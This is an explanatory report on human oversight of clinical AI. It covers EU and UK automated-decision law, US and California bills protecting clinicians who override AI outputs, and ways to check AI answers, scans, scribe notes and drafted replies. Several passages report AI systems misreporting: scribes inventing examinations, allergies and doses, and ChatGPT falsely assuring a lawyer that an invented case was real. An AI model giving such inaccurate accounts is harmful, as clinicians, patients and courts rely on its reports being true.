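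Developers usually decide whether their software meets the four criteria, so the FDA may never examine a product whose developer says it does. The FDA's nonbinding guidance says that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases to find out whether clinicians can review the basis for the software's recommendations. Neither the criteria nor the guidance gives clinicians a right to reject the output, although some American bills would.

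### When a decision is "solely" automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a specific law authorises. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

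The word "solely" seems to let organisations avoid the rule easily by having an employee approve every output and then saying that a person decided. Regulators had anticipated this by 2019. Mondaq's *ICO blogs on meaningfulness of human involvement in AI systems* summarises their position that a reviewer must actively check the recommendation, consider all the available data and any additional factors, and have the authority and competence to challenge it.

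In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank that receives it "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused someone a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score, and SCHUFA maintained that the decision was the bank's. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant could have been unable to get the score explained, because the bank could not explain it and SCHUFA, having made no decision, would not have had to. The same reasoning could apply to a health insurer that buys in a risk score and nearly always follows it, though the court did not define how strong the reliance has to be.

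The UK has since replaced Article 22. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes how the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 turned a general prohibition with narrow exceptions into a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Decisions based on health data and other sensitive information remain more tightly restricted, so hospitals gain less freedom from the change than lenders do.

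The 2025 Act also defines a decision as "solely" automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The law-enforcement version of the test, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), requires anyone applying it to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of personal data to predict or evaluate things about someone.

In March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, set out its interpretation of human review in draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Leiu (2026) explains in *Automated decision-making* that the review must happen while the decision can still change, and that the reviewer needs training and the power to change it. Occasional spot checks are not enough, according to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM some relaxations but no free pass*. Inside Privacy's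 *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* adds that reviewers must understand the system's logic and limits. The hurried claim reviews reported at Cigna would probably not have met this standard.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. Involvement happens during the decision-making and can take the decision outside the rules on automated decisions. Intervention happens afterwards, when the affected person asks for a review. A hospital that lets patients appeal to a doctor has provided a safeguard, but its original decision may still have been solely automated.

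### Testing whether oversight works

An organisation can easily record that a person approved an output, but showing that the person thought about it is much harder. Participants at a round table on automated recruitment, described in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, named this as a key challenge. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

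Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) relays the regulator's advice to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Routine agreement alone would prove little, because people reviewing an accurate system should agree with it most of the time.

The AI Act has the same problem. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists, which are simple but may not show whether oversight is effective, with experiments on human overseers, which take more resources and depend on the setting. With a checklist, an assessor could confirm that a sepsis alert has an override button, that the manual explains automation bias and that a trained nurse is on the rota, but not whether the nurse notices wrong alerts. Skitka's on-screen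 instruction to "Verify" each directive would have satisfied a checklist, but it did not reduce errors.

Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways for it to succeed. People can take over when the system fails, detect and correct its errors, or work with it so well that the combination outperforms either alone. Ward staff might manage well when the alert system goes down and still fail to recognize most of its wrong alerts, so anyone testing oversight has to specify which kind of success they are measuring.

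Measuring how often staff catch a system's errors in ordinary use takes many cases. If a system is wrong 2% of the time, a hospital would need about 5,000 outputs to collect 100 errors, and someone would have to establish the right answer independently for each output. If staff caught half of those errors, the estimated detection rate would still have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Planting wrong outputs in a simulation is quicker and puts no patients at risk, but staff who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual.

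The AI Act also divides duties between the developer and the hospital, which makes oversight harder to secure. Assessors examine a device before it goes on sale, so they cannot observe the nurses who will use it or how many patients those nurses will have. The hospital can observe its nurses but cannot redesign the device. If staff oversaw an alert well in the developer's trial but badly on a short-staffed night shift, both the developer and the hospital might be able to show that they had complied with the Act.

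## Is the right to reject protected by law?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can override an output. A hospital could buy such a system and still discipline a nurse for overriding it. Her protection from punishment depends on what the law lets her employer do afterwards. No software stopped Beebe from leaving her patient's blood undrawn, but she believed that her hospital could discipline her if she turned out to be wrong.

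American legislators have drafted three texts to restrain employers: a federal bill, a California bill that the governor vetoed, and a California law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. An invented case helps compare them. Software in an emergency department assigns a man with back pain to level 4 on a five-level scale, where level 1 is the most urgent. The triage nurse sees that he is pale and sweating, suspects a tear in his main artery, and moves him to level 2. Her manager gives her a written warning for departing from the software's level.

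### The Right to Override Act

U.S. Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997) on 9 October 2025, and it went to the Senate committee that handles health and labour. It is still a bill and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The bill applies to any technology that uses algorithms or models to support decisions and that produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. The algorithms or models may come from clinical guidelines or from patterns in training data, so the bill would cover both a simple risk calculator and a language model. To override means "making a decision contrary to such output". The bill protects doctors, nurses and other licensed professionals, including those whom insurers employ to decide on coverage. It binds their employers, as well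 as hospitals that don't employ a doctor but grant them the right to admit patients.

Each employer would need a policy that lets professionals override an output "in a timely manner" if, in their own judgment at the time, doing so is appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. Because the test is their judgment at the time, the nurse's decision would still qualify if the man with back pain turned out to have a strained muscle. "Appropriate for the patient" is also an easier test to meet than the FSMB's. For example, a doctor who prefers the better of two acceptable drugs would meet it.

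Employers would have to tell staff that they may override algorithmic outputs, and train them in when and how to do so. The training would also have to cover each system's limitations and possible biases. Employers would also have to set up a committee to review the policy at least quarterly, with at least as many non-managers as managers, including any union that represents the staff. Nurses could report recurring false alerts to this committee.

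The bill prohibits an employer from taking an "adverse employment action" against a professional for an override that complies with these rules. Such actions include dismissal, demotion, any disciplinary action, a retaliatory investigation, a poor performance review, the loss of admitting privileges and a more burdensome schedule. A hospital could not, for example, punish the nurse by giving her every weekend shift.

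Two federal departments would share enforcement. The health department's civil rights office would handle complaints about policies, training and committees, much as it handles complaints about medical privacy. The Labor Department would handle retaliation, with penalties of up to $76,987 per violation and ten times that for repeat violations. A worker could also sue for up to three times her losses, plus $5,000 to $20,000 for each act of retaliation, and the court could reinstate her while the case continued. She could sue even if her contract required private arbitration.

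For complaints to the Labor Department, the bill uses the burden of proof from a law that protects airline whistleblowers. Under that law, a worker must show that her protected act contributed to the punishment. The employer then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway. The triage nurse would have an easy case because the warning cites her override as the reason.

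She would have a harder time in a dispute over staffing. Suppose software scored her ward's patients as needing four nurses, but she thought they needed five and refused to take another patient. The bill's definition probably covers a staffing score, since it does not mention diagnosis or treatment. But the bill protects only decisions within a professional's scope of practice, and the hospital would argue that managers set the number of nurses.

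Hart's case shows another gap in the ban on retaliation. He did not dispute the alert, but he refused to give the fluids the protocol called for. If the software itself had not recommended fluids, his refusal was not "contrary to such output", and the ban might not have covered him.

The bill does not protect professionals from malpractice or negligence claims over care they provided by overriding an output. It would require employers' policies to prohibit sharing "override data" (records of how far staff follow or depart from outputs) about any identifiable professional, except to explain a decision to a patient or in legal proceedings. This would address the WMA's worry about managers who count overrides, but it also seems to keep the records from a hospital's own quality reviewers, who would have good reason to look if one nurse kept rejecting correct alerts. The bill lets hospitals review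 how well the AI performs but contains no exception for reviewing clinicians.

### AB 2575 and the governor's veto

California Assemblymember Liz Ortega introduced AB 2575 in February 2026. The California Labor Federation and the California Nurses Association, part of National Nurses United, sponsored the bill. The early version took its definition of decision support almost word for word from the federal bill and required hospitals to give staff a written notice about each tool.

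According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026), the notice was originally going to tell workers that they could override an output if, in their judgment, this was "appropriate for the patient". In April, Ortega agreed to limit this to overrides "necessary to meet the applicable standard of care" or to comply with the law. The MPS white paper and the FSMB differ on the same point, and the amended notice takes the FSMB's narrower approach.

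Successive official digests collected by CalMatters (2026) show that a later version replaced the notice with a right to request information about the systems, and that the final version contained neither. Dropping the notice was a loss because Beebe and her employer disagreed about whether she was free to override, and a written sentence could have settled that before the alert appeared.

GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), a page from a service that tracks legislation, reproduces the version of the bill that both houses passed, which kept the ban on retaliation. Under that version, employers could not retaliate or discriminate against staff who care directly for patients "based solely on" their having overridden a decision support system's output or relied on it. Unlike the federal bill, it protected reliance as well as rejection, which is an improvement because a law that protects only overriding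 gives an anxious nurse a reason to override.

Workers still had to meet the standard of care, stay within their scope of practice and follow their employer's written policies, except any policy that required them to "accept, defer to, or refrain from overriding" an output. A worker could complain to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces labour law. The commissioner could order temporary relief, issue a citation or sue.

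The triage nurse would have won if her warning gave the override as its only reason, but a well-advised hospital would have given a different reason. Its triage policy might require nurses to record a reason and inform the charge nurse before changing a level, and a nurse in a hurry might do neither. The hospital could then discipline her for breaking the policy. If the policy required a doctor's approval first, as Beebe thought hers did, the nurse and the hospital would disagree about whether it was a ban on overriding or a procedure, and the bill did not make clear which it was. In the staffing dispute she would probably have had no case, because the final definition covered only AI that aids clinical decisions about the timing of care, diagnosis or treatment.

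Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), he considered the "solely based on" test impractical and thought the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards of care. He praised the bill's aims and urged the legislature to try again.

He was right about the word "solely". Employers often have several reasons for disciplining someone, and can usually find another if they need one. To uphold a complaint, the commissioner would have had to rule out every reason except the override. Yet Ortega had accepted the word in April, along with other amendments to the bill, to address opponents' concerns. Hospitals would like the federal bill's test less, but it would be easier to apply because the override would only need to have contributed to the punishment.

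The objection about medical expertise is weaker. The final text required the commissioner to determine why the employer acted, not whether the worker had met the standard of care. An official needs no medical training to doubt a manager who wrote the warning before anyone had read the patient's chart. If the hospital maintained that moving the man to level 2 was dangerous triage, however, the commissioner would have to judge whether it really believed that, which is difficult without some knowledge of triage. A power to ask the state's nursing board for an opinion would have answered most of this objection.

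Newsom had also vetoed an earlier attempt, a bill on health technology, clinical guidelines and workers' rights written for the same part of the Labor Code (LegiScan, *AB 858*, 2022). A third attempt would probably go to his successor, since the 2026 session is Newsom's last, according to Johnson (2026) in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*.

### What California enacted instead

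On the day of the veto, Newsom signed AB 1979, a bill by Assembly member Mia Bonta that the nurses' association had also sponsored. According to the law firm Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), the law requires health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to preserve a licensed professional's ability to exercise independent judgment when a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care.

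Some descriptions made the law sound stronger than it is. KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) reported that a doctor or nurse would have the final say, and Holland & Knight used the heading "The Clinician Makes the Final Call". The law protects the ability to exercise judgment but does not require anyone to use it, and it does not settle who prevails when a nurse and her manager disagree.

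Earlier drafts of the law required more. The original bill prohibited using AI to replace professional judgment. In April the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced this with a ban on basing clinical decisions solely on an output. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) records that the July amendments deleted that ban. They also replaced the rule that professionals exercise judgment when approving AI-based decisions with the employer's duty to take reasonable steps. Under the law as signed, a triage nurse could accept every level the software assigned without checking any of them, and the hospital would still comply as long as she had been able to disagree.

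AB 1979 is stricter about work that no professional does. A hospital may not use AI to perform, on its own, a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people, or to direct or instruct unlicensed staff in performing one. If the law reserves triage for nurses, the hospital cannot leave it to the software or to a receptionist following the software's prompts. Trainees may use AI under supervision, and AB 1979 exempts appointment booking, reminders and similar tasks.

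Licensing boards enforce these rules. A doctor who breaks them answers to one of the state's two medical boards. A board can also ask a court for an injunction or restraining order to the extent that a violation amounts to practising without a licence. This remedy suits a case in which software does a nurse's job, but not one in which a manager pressures a licensed nurse. The July version also specified penalties for hospitals and clinics. The digests in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show that the final version no longer made a health facility's violation of the AI rules a crime.

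This law would do little for the triage nurse. It does not ban retaliation or let her file a complaint with the Labor Commissioner. She could argue that a hospital that punishes overrides is not preserving anyone's ability to judge independently, and this would be a good argument if the hospital did so routinely. But if it had only warned her once, the hospital could cite its training, override button and written policy as reasonable steps. The staffing dispute would probably fall outside the law, which defines decision support as the final AB 2575 does.

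Another new California law, SB 947, might help the nurse if a program flagged her for overriding too often and her manager acted on that flag alone. According to Holland & Knight, from 1 July 2027 an employer may not discipline or dismiss someone based only on software output, and a person must corroborate the decision with other evidence. The law would not apply if the manager had read the chart and disagreed with her.

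### The unions' case and the hospitals' case

In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*, Ortega said that health care workers were in a "double bind" because they get blamed if they follow a wrong output and risk retaliation if they override it. Carmen Comsti of the nurses' association said that nurses have a duty to advocate for their patients, which includes alerting doctors and the hospital to anything they believe would not benefit a patient. This duty is the unions' best argument, because if nurses have a professional duty to object, the law should not let an employer punish them for objecting.

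The unions' evidence consists largely of workers' accounts. Sandy Reding, the association's president, said in National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* that nurses catch errors every day before they reach the bedside. The number of nurses hospitals have disciplined for overriding an output would be more direct evidence of whether a law is needed. But a low number would not prove the unions wrong, because nurses who expect to be punished for overriding an output tend to comply with it, as Beebe did.

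The unions also want to protect jobs. In the same press release, the head of the state's labour federation said that AB 2575 would ensure that AI tools "do not replace our jobs". The final text of AB 2575 did not do this, although AB 1979's ban on AI performing licensed work might. The unions' interest in protecting jobs is a reason to examine their claims about patient safety carefully, but it has no bearing on whether retaliation happens.

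The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, joined hospitals, insurers and technology companies in opposing AB 2575. The coalition's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (California Hospital Association, 2026), sent to senators in August, argued that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override outputs without review, and would expose hospitals to liability for correcting a clinician's error through peer review or discipline. Its July letter, *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (California Hospital Association, 2026), maintained that clinicians already keep full oversight and that hospitals assess every tool before putting it into use, with input from the staff who will use it.

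The complaint that the bill was too broad was fair at first. Technology groups pointed out that the original AB 2575 could cover note-taking and scheduling software, and the hospitals' coalition gave basic medication alerts as an example. Legislators then narrowed the definition, though the federal bill still uses the broad one. A broad definition is expensive when a law requires documents about every tool. Capitol Weekly reported state estimates that the bill would cost the public health department $1.8 million to $3.6 million a year and the Labor Commissioner $3 million to $7 million. A broad definition matters much less for a ban on retaliation, since a nurse who sensibly ignores a simple medication alert deserves the same protection as one who ignores a machine-learning score. Legislators had also removed the disclosure rules from AB 2575 by the time Newsom vetoed it.

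AB 1979 drew similar criticism. Its opponents included Epic, which makes the sepsis alert used in Chicago, and the hospital group Kaiser Permanente, which wanted amendments. They argued that the bill was too rigid and failed to distinguish AI that informs a clinical decision from AI that replaces one. The signed version roughly makes that distinction by allowing AI to inform a professional but prohibiting it from doing licensed work alone.

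The hospitals are only partly right that the bills duplicate existing duties. A clinician already has a professional duty to use her own judgment, but that duty binds only her, so a hospital does not breach it by disciplining her for using it. AB 1979 adds a mild duty on the employer, and AB 2575 would have penalized retaliation.

Since April, AB 2575 had stated that workers must still meet the standard of care, so a hospital could have disciplined a nurse whose override fell below it. The warning about "unrestrained authority" therefore does not fit the bill's wording. David Simon of the hospital association read the bill as protecting clinicians from "remedial actions" after a harmful override, but the word "solely" made it more likely to protect employers. Hospitals did have reason to worry about the cost of answering complaints, including groundless ones, and some managers might have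 stopped reviewing harmful overrides to avoid complaints.

The hospitals maintained both that clinicians already have full authority and that protecting it would be dangerous. These claims are consistent if authority comes with accountability, as when a surgeon decides how to operate but must answer for operating badly. Ortega agreed that clinicians must still follow the standard of care. The remaining disagreement is largely about proof. Under AB 2575, a nurse would have needed evidence that her override was the only reason she was punished. Under the federal bill, once she had linked the override to the punishment, the hospital would have to prove that it would have punished her anyway. Hospitals write their own personnel files, so who bears the burden of proof could easily decide the case.

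## How does a practitioner check an output, and what does checking cost?

A practitioner who follows or rejects an output may later have to justify the decision to a manager, a licensing board or a court, and will need evidence other than the output to do so. The source of that evidence depends on what the system produced. A doctor can check a cited answer against its sources, an image finding against the image, and a draft note against the conversation and the patient's record.

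### An answer with citations

Some language models answer clinical questions with a recommendation and a list of references. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) explains that a doctor who wants to verify such an answer has to check whether the sources exist and contain what the model attributes to them, whether the model has interpreted them correctly, and whether its conclusion follows from them and suits the patient.

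Suppose a doctor asks a model whether a 78-year-old man with kidney disease should take a new drug to prevent strokes. The model recommends the drug and cites a clinical trial and a guideline. The doctor opens both and finds that they are real and that the trial reported fewer strokes. She then reads the trial's methods, which may show that the trial excluded people with advanced kidney disease, or that the benefit was too small to be sure of. Even if the model described both documents correctly, they may not justify its recommendation. The guideline may support treating men like him, and the trial may show that the drug works better than a placebo, without either giving a reason to prefer it to the drug he already takes.

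Ashoo, a physician, considers the first step straightforward and the second slow, and doubts that anyone has time for the third. He asks why a doctor would use AI at all if she must still read the studies, weigh them and reach her own conclusion. The model can still help by finding a trial she would have missed, even if she does all the reading herself. But if she wanted a conclusion without the reading, a proper check removes most of the benefit.

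Many models also explain their answers, but checking the explanation is no substitute for checking the sources. Ashoo warns that the model generates the explanation too, so it may not accurately describe how the model reached its conclusion. A model that has misread a trial can argue clearly and persuasively from the misreading, and asking it whether it is sure only produces more text from the same model. An explanation is still useful as a list of things to look up. If it mentions that the man's kidney function is normal, the doctor can check his latest blood test, which is independent evidence. The risk of an inaccurate explanation is also a reason to be wary of the FSMB's request for "a reasonable interpretation" of how a tool reached its output, since a physician could satisfy it by repeating what the model wrote.

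### An image finding

A radiologist can check the software's finding most independently by reading the whole scan and settling on her own findings before she displays the software's marks. If she first sees a coloured box around a suspected bleed, it may draw her eye to that spot and make her search the rest of the scan less carefully. Her opinion is then partly a reaction to the output.

Where her reading and the software's output differ, she looks again. If the software marked a bright patch that she passed over, she has to decide whether it is blood or a harmless calcium deposit. If she found a bleed that the software did not mark, the missing mark is no reason to withdraw her finding. An earlier scan, further imaging or a colleague's opinion can help if she remains unsure. Agreement is reassuring but does not prove that the reading is right, because both she and the software can miss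 a faint bleed.

This procedure takes longer than reading the scan without software, because the radiologist does all her usual work and then compares her reading with the software's marks. The benefit has to come from the errors she corrects, or from using the software to put urgent scans at the top of the queue. A hospital that bought the software to get through more scans per hour will be tempted to show her the marks first, which would make the check much less independent.

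### A draft note

AI scribes are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical notes. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells professionals to check the notes every time, "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review", and to correct any mistakes before the notes go into the record. Prompt checking matters because the doctor relies partly on memory of the conversation to check them. The guidance also suggests telling patients that the practice will delete the recording once the professional has checked the notes. After the deletion, nobody can check the notes against the recording.

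In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) provide most of the useful detail on what to look for. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none involving real patients, through three commercial scribes and examined the 565 resulting notes. They advise doctors to check allergies and medicines especially closely. One note gave half the dose of paracetamol that the doctor had prescribed. In another consultation, about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. Such an error might lead a later doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

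Two of the three scribes recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations, including a description of a rash that the clinician had said aloud they could not examine. Notes also recorded plans as completed actions, such as a heart tracing that reception had yet to book. Fox and colleagues suggest checking the patient's name and sex if the software did not take them from the record, since one scribe gave a chemotherapy drug as a patient's name. The doctor should also check that the note includes any diagnosis she gave the patient, because one product repeatedly left out the diagnosis while keeping the advice that followed from it.

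Some errors look plausible unless the reader has the patient's record open. One scribe replaced Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, with cetirizine, an antihistamine. Someone with itchy skin might well take either, so a tired doctor could miss the mistake, but the prescription list would show which was right.

Omissions are harder to find because there is no wrong sentence to notice. Before opening the draft, a doctor can jot down the main points of the consultation, such as the complaint, the findings, the diagnosis and any warnings, and then look for each one in the draft. A doctor who starts by reading the draft is likely to judge whether it makes sense, and a note can make sense even if it omits the weight loss the patient mentioned.

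A doctor who relied on an interpreter can't catch the interpreter's errors by checking an AI scribe's note against memory, because the doctor would remember the same errors. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, a study of simulated consultations, two scribes carried 11 and 12 of an interpreter's 20 errors into their notes. NHS England suggests that when a scribe has translated the consultation, someone who understands the language may need to check the note. The same precaution would make sense with a human interpreter.

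In Britain, whether a scribe is regulated as a medical device also depends partly on whether a clinician will review its output, as with the American exemption for decision support. According to NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, some scribes that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review do not count as medical devices.

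### How often drafts are wrong

Fox and colleagues found at least one error in 31.3% of the notes. They used one AI model to propose errors, then had that model and a second one from a different developer each try to refute every proposal. Of 5,898 proposals, 618 survived. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 surviving findings in a blind check, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another sample. The scribes had no access to patient records, which in many hospitals would have supplied names and dates. If invented identities and dates are not counted, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

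These figures depend heavily on how strict the reviewers were. When Fox and colleagues gave the same model a more lenient instruction for accepting proposed errors, the share it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79%. Depending on the standard, 28% to 97% of the notes they sampled contained an error. A hospital therefore learns little from comparing two suppliers' error rates unless both suppliers counted errors the same way.

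The choice of unit also affects how large an error rate looks. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors compared 450 AI-written notes with the transcripts, sentence by sentence. They found invented content in 1.47% of the notes' sentences and omissions of 3.45% of the transcripts' sentences. That is roughly four invented sentences for every ten notes and nearly four omissions per note. Most of the omissions were minor, but 286, or about two for every three notes, could have changed the diagnosis or treatment.

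Doctors who judged their own drafts found fewer problems. At UC Davis, the health system where Beebe worked, 31 physicians volunteered to try an AI scribe in 2024. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians found omissions in 18% of the 356 drafts they assessed and invented content in 11.5%. They found an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected in 5.3% of the drafts. But they were checking partly from memory, so they could have forgotten the same details that the scribe had left out.

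The physicians at UC Davis left 14.9% of 960 drafts unedited. Many of these may have needed no changes, since the physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they assessed, but it is also possible that some physicians did not read them. The differences between physicians are harder to interpret, because either carelessness or a strong preference for one's own style could explain why one changed 1.9% of the words on average and another changed 69.3%.

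Ontario approved 20 suppliers of AI scribes for its doctors after testing their products on two simulated consultations. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that nine of the 20 products had invented information, 12 had recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and 17 had missed important details of a patient's mental health in at least one test. Accuracy counted for 20 of the 530 points in the evaluation, and a supplier could score zero on it and still win approval. Will Falk, a consultant, objected that the tests were several years old and that newer products are better (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). He may well be right, but doctors were choosing from a list that officials had based on those tests.

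The Auditor General also reported that the software did not require doctors to confirm that they had checked each note, and recommended adding this requirement. A doctor could still give that confirmation without having read the note.

AI drafts also need to be compared with notes that doctors write themselves. HealthDay (2026) reports that researchers gave five standard consultations to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers, and 30 raters scored the AI notes lower in all five. But human notes have gaps too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes in public research collections with the transcripts and found important discrepancies in every one, most often missing facts. Some of these omissions may be sensible brevity. However, a doctor who approves a draft may not realise that anything is missing, because she did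 not decide what to leave out as she would when writing the note herself.

### When checking saves time

A draft saves time only if checking and correcting it take less time than writing from scratch. Let W be the time it takes to write a note, R the time it takes to check a draft, C the time it takes to correct a faulty one, and p the share of drafts that the doctor corrects. The draft saves time on average if

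R + p × C < W.

Suppose a doctor takes six minutes to write a note. Checking a draft properly takes her two minutes, half the drafts need correcting, and each correction takes three minutes. With drafts, she spends an average of 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 minutes per note, which saves her 2.5 minutes per note, or 50 minutes over 20 patients.

Now suppose she only skims each draft for 30 seconds and notices half of the faulty ones. She corrects a quarter of all the drafts, so her average time per draft falls to 0.5 + 0.25 × 3, or 1.25 minutes. She saves 95 minutes over the day, nearly twice as much as before, but files five faulty notes. A manager who measures only time will think the scribe is working better. A large time saving is therefore ambiguous evidence of how well the scribe works, and a hospital should also measure the errors left in the final notes.

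If the doctor instead replayed a 15-minute recording to check every sentence, R alone would exceed the time it takes to write the note. In *VeriFact*, a Stanford research project, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) broke summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays into 13,290 statements, and three clinicians checked each one against the patient's record. The work took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per check. At that rate, checking a summary of 30 statements would take over an hour. A doctor who had treated the patient would be much quicker than these clinicians, who had not, but she would still have to choose which statements to look up.

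In practice, doctors check selectively, and a list like that of Fox and colleagues helps them focus on the places where errors are common and dangerous. It makes sense to look up every drug dose but leave an awkward phrase about the patient's holiday uncorrected. The risk is that they miss an error outside the usual places.

Savings from AI scribes appear to be modest. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the 'modest savings' chapter* describes research in which doctors who used them gained enough time for about half an extra visit a week, but did not significantly reduce their after-hours work on records. MDLinx suggests they may have spent that time reviewing drafts.

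### Drafted replies to patients

Drafting software can save less time on messages, because a short reply takes little time to write. Hospitals in the US have tried software that drafts answers to the questions patients send through online portals. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), the family doctor Tim Burdick says that his colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He thinks that changing 75% of a draft may take a doctor longer than writing the reply herself, and guesses that the benefit is substantial only when less than 30% of the draft needs changing. These are one experienced doctor's estimates, and his team has not yet measured how long editing takes.

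*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much editing AI-drafted replies would need. Experienced clinicians wrote ideal replies to 300 messages, and a language model matched each sentence of those replies with the content of the AI drafts. When three small models wrote drafts without any special training, on average 7% of a draft's content matched the clinician's reply, and the draft contained 26% of what the clinician had written. Training the models on the hospital's past replies raised the first figure to 15% but lowered the second to 16%, so clinicians would have less to delete but more to add.

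The measure probably overstates the editing needed, since a doctor may send a sentence that she would not have written. It also treats one clinician's reply as the standard when another might have answered differently. But some of the differences between draft and reply were medical. A 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous, and the draft suggested that the medicine might require some changes to her diet. Her physician deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant. Nothing in the draft was obviously wrong, so proofreading would not have been enough to catch the omission. To catch it, a doctor has to think about the patient's symptoms before reading the draft, as a radiologist should look at the scan before the marks.

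Seegmiller and colleagues point out that a poor draft causes harm whether the clinician spends time correcting it or sends it uncorrected and gives the patient bad advice. Time pressure pushes her towards sending it uncorrected.

Clinicians can also ignore the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers 75 health professionals in New York, who used only 19.4% of the drafts. The software produced a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply, so staff had extra text to look at that could not save them time. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts saved about 20 seconds a reply at NYU, but that the researchers warned that reviewing and editing might cancel this out. At that rate, a doctor needs to send three replies from drafts to make up for one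 minute spent reading drafts that she rejects.

### Automated checks

If checking uses up the time saved, software might do some of it. VeriFact, the program that Chung and colleagues tested, breaks a summary into separate statements, searches the patient's record for passages relevant to each one, and has a language model judge whether the record supports it. Its verdicts agreed with the clinicians' settled judgments in up to 92.7% of cases, while the clinicians agreed with one another in at most 88.5%. They disagreed most over statements that at least one of them thought the record did not support, which are the ones a check is meant to catch. All the reviewers' verdicts on these statements matched only about a third of the time, so verification by a clinician is a less certain standard than it may sound.

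VeriFact checks only what a summary contains, so it cannot reveal a missing diagnosis. Fox and colleagues tested whether language models could find omissions by comparing a note with the transcript of the consultation. They made pairs of notes that were identical except for one error and had models score both. Across eight setups, the models scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, and in 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would have achieved 50%.

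Fox and colleagues got better results by having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The most sensitive version is useful, but it flagged only 36.9% of the notes that had an omission, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of sound notes. Doctors may not share the model's weakness with omissions. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, though this doesn't show whether they caught many of either.

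Software could sensibly look for invented content and altered details while the doctor concentrates on what is missing. She may then wrongly assume that an unflagged note is sound, which would be an error of omission like those Skitka's students made. A checking model may also miss the same kinds of error as the model that wrote the draft, especially if both come from the same company. Comparing the draft with the record or the recording makes the check independent, and a second model that sees only the draft adds little.

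### Lawyers and invented citations

When a language model drafts a legal argument with citations, lawyers have to check that the cited cases exist, and courts can punish them if they don't. A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that the legal claims are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, lawyers submitted decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT had answered that it was. In June 2023 the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after finding that they had stood by the decisions when the court questioned whether the cases existed.

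The problem continued after the fine. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about invented material, which held several hundred by the end of 2025. The American Bar Association's 2024 ethics opinion requires lawyers to check the output of generative AI tools, but lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the task. A lawyer might glance over a suggested list of interview questions but must look up every case in a brief.

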